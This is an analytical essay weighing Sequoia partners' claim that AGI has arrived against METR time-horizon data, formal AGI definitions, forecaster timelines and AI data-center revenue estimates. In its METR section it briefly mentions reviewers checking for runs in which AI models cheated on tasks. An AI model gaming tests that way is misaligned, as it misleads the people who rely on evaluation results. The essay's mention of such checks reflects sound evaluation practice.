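# Pat Grady's claim that AGI has arrived, compared with AGI forecasts and warnings of an AI bubble

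## What Pat Grady and Sonya Huang claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, human-like ability across many kinds of task. The field has no agreed test for it, so anyone who announces its arrival also has to say what would count. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, wrote that AGI "is here, now" and said what they meant by it in *2026: This is AGI*, an essay published on the firm's website on 14 January 2026. A few weeks earlier, their colleague David Cahn had predicted on the same website that AGI would be delayed.

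A venture capital firm raises money from institutions such as university endowments (its limited partners) and uses it to buy stakes in young companies. Most of the stakes return little, and the profits come mainly from the few that grow to many times what the firm paid. The firm earns a yearly fee and a share of those profits. Sequoia is 54 years old. Grady has run it with Alfred Lin since its previous leader left in November 2025, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*. In August 2026 Sequoia committed $10 billion, its biggest bet so far, to AI and to the return of manufacturing, defence and energy work from abroad, as Dina reported in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and 'reindustrialization'* (2026).

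### The essay

Grady and Huang say that years ago they asked some leading researchers to define AGI, and the researchers admitted that each had their own definition but expected to recognise AGI when they saw it. The two investors say they have no authority to provide a technical definition. They define AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which they call a "functional" definition, meaning one based only on what a system gets done. They concede that this is imprecise and won't settle any philosophical debates, but argue that someone with a job to finish cares much more about whether the AI finishes it than about how.

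In their definition, Grady and Huang don't specify which things an AGI must figure out, how hard they may be or how often it has to succeed. A chess program figures something out too, but it doesn't fit their account of the process, which has three ingredients.

The first ingredient is knowledge, which a model acquires in pre-training, the long initial phase in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Grady and Huang credit pre-training with the success of ChatGPT in 2022. The second is reasoning, which they equate with inference-time compute, the extra computation a model uses while answering a question. They date this to late 2024 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The third is iteration, which they associate with long-horizon agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and correct their own mistakes without instructions for each step. They wrote that iteration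 had arrived "in the last few weeks", when Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and other coding agents crossed a capability threshold.

Grady and Huang say two techniques keep an agent on track for longer. AI laboratories use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for attempts that work. Companies that build products on these models write agent harnesses, software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. For instance, a harness can condense the record of earlier work before it exceeds the model's memory.

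Since only iteration was new, the case for AGI in January 2026 rests on the agents, and the essay's main example is a recruiting task. A startup founder asks an agent to find someone to lead developer relations, the job of winning over outside programmers. The person should be technical enough to earn senior engineers' respect and should enjoy Twitter. The agent first searches LinkedIn for people with similar titles at competing firms and gets hundreds of profiles, but it can't tell much from them about who is good. It then finds more than 50 conference speakers on YouTube and keeps those whose talks drew strong engagement. When it checks them on Twitter, half are inactive or only repeat their employer's posts, and about a dozen have a real following. Next it looks for people who have posted less in the past three months, which can be a sign of boredom at work. That leaves three people, one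 of whom has just announced a new role and another of whom founded a company that recently raised money. The third works at a startup that has laid off marketing staff, has 14,000 followers and gave her latest talk on the founder's own field. The agent drafts her an email suggesting a casual conversation, completing the whole search in 31 minutes.

The recruiting story illustrates iteration well, because the agent drops an uninformative search and tries another, but it is weak evidence. Grady and Huang name neither the founder nor the agent, and the story ends at a draft email, before anyone could learn whether the candidate wanted the job or would have been good at it. A dip in someone's posting may also just mean they were on holiday. Agents have improved fastest at work that a computer can check, and nobody can score a search like this automatically.

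Their other test is whether a customer can hire the agent, an idea they credit to the investor Sarah Guo. They think customers already can, and they list products by the job each one does. They list Harvey's agents as a law firm's associate, OpenEvidence's Deep Consult as a medical specialist, Traversal's agents as the engineer who keeps online services running, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude as AI researchers. The list includes no measurements. They admit that agents still hallucinate, lose context and sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path", but they consider these failures "increasingly fixable".

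Two days after publication, the pair gave an interview that made the claim much narrower. According to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026), Grady tied the threshold to Claude Code and to Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Huang said they were not predicting superintelligence or AI that rapidly improves itself. She argued that even if all research stopped, the abilities available that month would support enormous businesses. She worried that some founders had concluded that building a company was pointless because AGI would soon solve everything. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AGI will change GDP much, because sectors such as healthcare resist it. In response, Huang conceded that there is a gap between digital and physical work but pointed to progress in robotics. In this interpretation, "AGI has arrived" means roughly that agents have become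 good enough to sell finished work, which many people who would reject the essay's title could accept.

### The keynote and the Boston College briefing

Grady returned to the theme at AI Ascent, a conference that Sequoia held in San Francisco on 20 April 2026 for more than 150 founders and researchers. In the firm's summary, *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), he presents AI as a revolution in computation, compares it to the car rather than a faster horse, and declares that the cars have arrived. Hunter G, in *Sequoia's 'This is AGI' talk, distilled*, explains that the internet, cloud computing and mobile phones changed how information spreads, while AI changes how machines process it. Huang again listed three ingredients, now models, tools and harnesses. In January, the harness had been one of two techniques rather than an ingredient.

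Grady also told founders to exploit the "diffusion gap", the distance between what models can do and what the largest American companies have put to use. The idea answers the objection that if AGI existed, most offices would look more different than they do. thehuman2ai's *Sequoia AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports figures from the conference showing that nearly 30 percent of Fortune 500 companies pay AI startups, but only one in five has mature rules for governing autonomous agents. These figures fit Grady's idea, but they could also mean that companies have tried agents on their own work and found them unreliable.

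In late September 2026, Grady recorded a 15-minute briefing for the investment committee of Boston College, whose endowment invests in funds. *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Sequoia now dates AGI to November 2025, when Claude Code and Opus 4.5 showed that agents could carry out long, complex work on their own. January's "last few weeks" referred to the same event. Grady also told the committee that startup valuations in seven recent Sequoia deals had risen about 31-fold, on average, within one month.

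Grady's estimate of the market depends on the functional definition. He compares AI with a services market of $10 trillion to $20 trillion instead of the $650 billion software market, which makes the potential market 15 to 31 times larger. The larger figure applies only if customers can "hire" agents to work as staff, because agents would then compete for wages and professional fees rather than software budgets. Even then, the figure is based on what people now charge for the work, so agents that did it for less would bring in less revenue.

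### How METR measures time horizons

Grady and Huang base the essay's one numerical forecast on the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. They put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

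METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on its tasks. The geometric mean of their successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable timing, it falls back on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. The AI then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. With *t* for that length, *h* for the model's 50% horizon and *b* for the steepness of the curve, the chance is

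P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

At t = h, P is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which P is 0.8, and it equals h divided by 4^(1/b).

The two horizons can differ greatly. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a *b* of about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. At 99%, the same curve gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% figures, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

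The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where retrying helps.

### The forecast, reworked

Grady and Huang write that agents can "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". Assuming that time doubles every seven months, they expect agents to manage a full day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. Eight hours is 16 times 30 minutes, so reaching it takes four doublings, or 28 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table extends this calculation to other lengths of work and adds a faster doubling time of four months.

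| Length of task | Hours | Doublings from 30 minutes | Date at seven months | Date at four months | Essay's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 8 | 4.0 | May 2028 | May 2027 | 2028 |
| Calendar day | 24 | 5.6 | April 2029 | November 2027 | |
| Working year | 2,000 | 12.0 | January 2033 | January 2030 | |
| Calendar year | 8,760 | 14.1 | April 2034 | September 2030 | 2034 |
| Working century | 200,000 | 18.6 | November 2036 | March 2032 | |
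| Calendar century | 876,000 | 20.7 | February 2038 | December 2032 | 2037 |

The essay's dates fit its doubling time only if a day means eight hours of work and a year means working around the clock. This inconsistency hardly matters, because getting the length of a year wrong by a factor of four shifts the date by two doublings, a little over a year. The doubling time matters far more, and Grady and Huang chose the slower estimate. METR had already noted in its 2025 paper that progress might have sped up in 2024. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months. At that pace, the projected date for a century of work moves from 2038 to 2032.

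Their starting point of thirty minutes is also lower than METR's headline figure at the time. Eleven days before the essay, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gave the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 50 minutes. Thirty minutes is much closer to GPT-5's 80% horizon, so "reliably" probably means something like 80%, though Grady and Huang don't give a success rate. This would also make the figure consistent with an earlier passage in which they describe agents working for hours at a time.

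The forecast for a day of work proved too cautious almost immediately, measured at a 50% success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how her own prediction, made on the day the essay appeared, was also too cautious. She had expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at around 12 hours. At a seven-month doubling time, that increase from Opus 4.5 would have taken nine months. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 may have fallen short of a working day. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

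On 20 November 2026, METR published its newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

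The horizon estimates are uncertain. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. In March METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The full 35% cut would reduce a 12-hour horizon to about eight hours. The pace of progress looks more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

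Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor may not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Above 30 minutes difficulty rose again, so going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger step than going from 3 minutes to 30. Grady and Huang start their extrapolation at 30 minutes, and their seven-month average includes the period when models were moving through the easier range. This should have made their forecast too optimistic, but the best horizon rose from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 12 hours in about six months, entirely within the range where difficulty increases with length.

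The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble the work an agent would be hired to do. They are self-contained, well-specified software tasks that a computer can score. The human testers see the code for the first time, like a new hire or a freelancer. Wiblin thinks someone who already knew the code might plausibly need only a tenth of the time in some cases. A time horizon also refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs, and METR finds that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The recruiting agent's 31 minutes therefore can't be compared with the 30 minutes of reliable work. A person might need a couple of hours for the same search, which would put it well outside the range that Grady and Huang consider reliable.

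The century of work has a similar problem. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of an AI could divide them up. Grady and Huang's examples of a century's work include mining every customer support ticket ever filed, which is mostly a large number of short tasks and wouldn't need a long horizon. Their example of rewriting the whole American tax code to be coherent probably would need one.

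The November results were weaker on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and its staff judged none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing whom to recruit looks more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

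Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their models handle employees' real work. From a composite of benchmark scores, Naam reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's data and 177 times the one from Google's. Those estimates are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, less than the half hour that Grady and Huang assumed in January. Naam discusses several objections, including that the composite may be a poor stand-in for METR's measurements, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. When he compares like models with like, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. METR's human timings may be off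 by a factor of about two, which is much too small to explain those ratios, and most of the gap probably arises because the work is messy.

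## How the claim compares with formal definitions and forecasts of AGI

AI still does badly at messy work. This weakness matters a great deal under most published definitions of AGI but very little under that of the investors Grady and Huang, who set no threshold. Other definitions set several thresholds, for how many kinds of task a system must handle, how well, compared with whom and at what cost.

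### Definitions with thresholds

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, how reliably, or at what price. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which he considers "clearly not reached".

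For years, OpenAI's contracts gave Microsoft, one of its main investors, a licence only to technology from before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from later models. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. That definition depended on earning potential rather than on how broad or advanced a system's abilities were. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so an announcement like Grady and Huang's would have had no effect under the agreement. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if they counted as AGI, and OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

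*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, rated AI systems on generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and on performance compared with people skilled at those tasks, rather than setting a single cut-off. In Todd's summary, a general system that beats half of skilled people is "competent AGI", one that beats 90 percent is "expert AGI", and one that beats everyone is superintelligent. The tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as planning or judging one's confidence in an answer. The paper's 2025 update still rated current AI as "emerging AGI", one level below competent.

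*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces DeepMind's vague "wide range" of tasks with ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total score. It defines an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, the newest model listed, scored 57%. GPT-5 was near the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and maths but far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing. Because the total is an average, a system that was perfect at nine abilities but couldn't form lasting memories would score 90%, even though few employers would want to hire it. Todd doubts that even 100% would be enough, because some missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

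The most exact definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) who answer regular surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
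- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition very strict. A system that surpassed the best lawyers, programmers and accountants wouldn't count if it failed at a fifth of an air traffic controller's tasks. The institute also made its definition a little less clear with a footnote about beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

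### The recruiting agent, definition by definition

Grady and Huang's main example, the agent that found a startup founder a candidate in 31 minutes, does very differently depending on the definition.

| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grady and Huang | Meets it | The agent dropped an uninformative search and tried others until one worked |
| OpenAI's charter | Meets the autonomy part, undecided on skill, fails on breadth | It worked alone, but nobody gave a human recruiter the same search, and current agents can't do most jobs |
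| *Levels of AGI* | Reaches "emerging", fails "competent" | It may be an expert at this one task, but the level depends on a wide range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails | GPT-5 was 43 points short, and a good search says little about the missing abilities |
| LEAP panel | Almost certainly meets the cost part, fails on performance | Computation is cheap next to a recruiter's time, but the agent would have to excel in every desk occupation |

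A single search can't show how broad an agent's abilities are, so the failures in the table are based on other evidence. Todd, writing around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, thought nearly anyone could still do better than AI at running a project that lasts several days, visual navigation, handling people who try to cheat them, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI runs on METR's tasks cost about 3% of what a person would. That is well below LEAP's limit of 500%.

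By July 2026, the evidence for AI's breadth was much stronger on tasks than on whole jobs. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, suggests AI may be close to meeting LEAP's standard. Wiblin puts the chance that a grader prefers the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at under 5%, though the graders are themselves AIs. On AA-Briefcase, which sets a month of messy office work, Fable completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, let an AI manage a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses are weaker evidence of the AI's limits than the egg order. OpenAI's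 definition concerns whole jobs, so the café and the month of office work are more relevant to it than GDPval.

### What the forecasters expect, and when

Forecasts of AGI need the same care, because nearly every forecaster has a different milestone. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). Korzekwa and others at the group reported the answers of 2,778 researchers to the October 2023 survey. More than 1,000 researchers answered the December 2024 survey, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median date for a mathematical milestone. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people have entered predictions for the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI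 2027* scenario, combines quantitative models with its members' judgment, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
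| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines outperform humans in every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | All occupations become fully automatable | 2116 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 |
| Metaculus | November 2026 | First general AI system | 15 April 2030 |
| Metaculus | Earlier in 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | 3 September 2027 |
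| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Some time in 2027 |

The LEAP experts' forecasts imply even odds of AGI by about 2057, later than their median date of 2050. That median assumes that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and the midpoint of those dates is about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians. The experts also gave a conditional 25% chance by 2039, which is 20% overall.

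The two dates from 2023 are hard to reconcile. Machines that outperform humans in every task could presumably do every job, yet the researchers forecast full automation of occupations 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to how AI Impacts framed the questions. If wording can move the median by 69 years, a survey's headline date is weak evidence of when anything will happen. The mathematical forecast from 2024 already looks wrong by decades. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

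Metaculus uses more specific criteria, which Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* shares. A single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges exchange text, images and audio files with it and try to expose it as a machine. It must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, so the Metaculus date depends partly on progress in robotics, which LEAP's definition leaves out.

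### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's newer data had convinced them that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he reduced his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

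Time horizons are an awkward basis for this because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a software team. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The method assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that the gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. After weighing other methods, Kokotajlo chose a median of November 2027, while Halstead chose January 2029 and Lifland January 2030.

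The November update concerned a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On 10 November, all the authors said it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

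The largest single cause was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI (on a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. The model had been far too slow, so they tried several simpler calculations too:

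- Extending the recent rate of progress in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

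These results agree quite well, but they aren't independent, since they draw heavily on METR's estimate and on data from one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. If AI again accounts for 80% of it, the part due to AI runs from about 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, AI would contribute no more in November than the authors assume it did in May, and most of the case for such a large revision would disappear.

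Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. They think the productivity reports may be too optimistic, and they tried to find out why their earlier model had failed but couldn't reach a firm answer. However, several of the calculations leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, and including it would bring the date closer.

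### The swing from 2025 to 2026

A year before that update, opinion had been moving the other way. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. The public regarded GPT-5 as a flop, and researchers in a popular interview series argued that AI still lacked something essential, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. In late October, the median forecast on Anthony's (2020) Metaculus question about general AI was June 2033.

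Opus 4.5 raised expectations within weeks. By December, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The median Metaculus forecast moved to 8 November 2030 and later to 15 April 2030. An older snapshot, from when the question had about 1,500 forecasters, also gave April 2030, so the median appears to have slipped by three years and then returned to its earlier date.

Measured progress had been much steadier. Wiblin points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks and has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. It showed no slump in late 2025, and GPT-5 was on trend. He thinks the breakthrough came from ordinary scaling and reinforcement learning, which made errors rare enough that delegating a well-specified task took less time than doing it. None of the supposedly missing abilities had arrived. People had thought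 the product had stopped improving when it just wasn't quite useful yet. Wiblin shortened his timelines by about a year between January and July. He would be shocked by fully automated AI research in 2026, can imagine it in 2027 and finds it plausible in 2028.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The gap between "already here" and every later date comes almost entirely from different definitions of AGI. Grady and Huang could accept LEAP's 2050 without changing their essay, because an agent can figure things out today even if no AI masters every desk job for another 24 years. Different milestones also explain why Metaculus's forecasts for "weakly general" and "general" systems, made at the same time, are about three years apart.

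The gap between 2027 and 2050, by contrast, mostly reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve. One of the AI Futures Project's milestones is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This demands more skill than LEAP's AGI, so it should arrive later, yet the project's forecasters give it a 35 to 65% chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts give their AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP adds conditions on cost, public sale and agreement among panelists, and its survey took place half a year earlier, before METR's estimate. Those differences might explain a few years of the gap.

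Forecasters also disagree when they are predicting the same milestone. LEAP's experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, its superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Some of these disagreements are about what the evidence means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that a forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. That is an important difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

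Wiblin traces the disagreement to four unknowns. Nobody knows how many of a researcher's skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. Current training may not produce some crucial abilities, such as original insight or learning from few examples. Training on work that a computer can check may or may not make models better at messy work, and the companies publish little about it. Even if a company automated all its researchers, a shortage of chips to run experiments might limit progress to about double its earlier pace. People can reasonably disagree about each of these, so they can look at the same METR chart and expect AGI in 2027 or in 2050.

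### Loose definitions and missing ones

A loose functional definition has an advantage over the strict ones because AI's abilities are very uneven, and a system can't meet a strict definition until its weakest skill is good enough. A system that did the work of most lawyers and programmers would transform both professions and still fail LEAP's test. Anyone who waited for a system to pass it before changing how they hire or invest would be years late.

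Grady and Huang's claim can't be shown wrong because their functional definition of AGI has no threshold. They can count any success as support and treat any failure as something to fix. A testable functional definition could require, for example, that an agent complete 80% of a recruiter's searches to the client's satisfaction for less than the recruiter's fee. Todd also thinks that calling current systems AGI makes people complacent, because if they are told AGI has arrived and life goes on much as before, they will conclude that it was never a big deal.

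Nathan Benaich, the investor behind Air Street Capital, went further and gave no definition. His *State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), the only explanation given is that AI is advancing so fast that Benaich expects AGI that year. Benaich grades his predictions every autumn, and Lee finds that the other eight describe events that somebody could in principle confirm, such as a US state passing a particular law. Without a definition, readers could disagree at the end of 2027 about whether AGI had arrived, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

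The report does contain evidence of rapid change. Lee cites its figures showing that the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to about $105 billion in late summer, and that the share of Anthropic's model research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The increase in Claude's share makes a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 easier to believe, but Benaich doesn't say whether that is what he means by AGI. Lee suggests in Benaich's defence that the line may be more of a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, and that leaving the term undefined could even be honest, since the date depends largely on the definition. Metaculus and the AI Futures Project deal with that problem by giving a separate date for each of several milestones.

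## David Cahn's question about who will pay for AI data centers

Revenue is much easier to measure than AGI. David Cahn, a colleague of Grady and Huang, has spent three years asking whether AI will bring in enough revenue to cover what technology companies are spending on data centers. He thinks AI is useful and that people will pay for it, but he doubts they will pay enough.

### Cahn's formula

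Cahn starts from the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. In *AI's $200B Question*, which he published in September 2023, he expected Nvidia to be selling $50 billion of GPUs a year by that December. He reckoned that each dollar spent on a GPU requires about another dollar for energy, so the data centers would cost $100 billion. The company using the chips to serve customers has to make money too. Cahn assumed a gross margin of 50%, which means that half its revenue is left after it has paid for the computing, so the revenue must be twice the cost. With N for Nvidia's yearly data-center revenue, the revenue R that customers must provide is

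R = N × 2 × 2

or $200 billion in this case. He updated the figure in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* and, most recently, in *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026). The last row of the table applies the same formula to Nvidia's November results.

| Date | Nvidia's data-center revenue, per year | Full cost of the data centers | Required revenue |
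|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 2026 | $430 billion | $861 billion | $1.72 trillion |

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion (about 93%), an annual pace of $430 billion. That is already 15% above the pace that Cahn's July figure implies for the following quarter. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that next quarter includes an extra week, so multiplying its revenue by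 four would overstate the annual pace. If the extra week is removed and data centers keep the same share of revenue, the requirement comes to about $1.8 trillion.

Both multipliers are rough, and their meaning has shifted. In 2023 the second dollar paid for energy, while in 2024 it also covered buildings and backup generators. Cahn defended the ratio by noting that Nvidia had presented the same one to analysts in October 2023. The original margin left out profit for the cloud company that owns the chips. By 2026 a single 50% margin had to cover both the seller of the AI product and the hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that runs enormous data centers. If each wanted a 50% margin, the required revenue would double again. Half the required revenue would still pay for the data centers, but would leave nothing for salaries, research or profit.

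Cahn also reaches $1.5 trillion by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026. The two methods cover different spending, so their agreement is weaker support for the figure than it seems. Hyperscalers bought only $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-center products that Nvidia sold last quarter, and their spending includes chips from other sources, such as Google's TPUs. Cahn expects the Nvidia method to produce increasingly low estimates as more companies use other chips and memory gets more expensive.

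### The $500 billion hole

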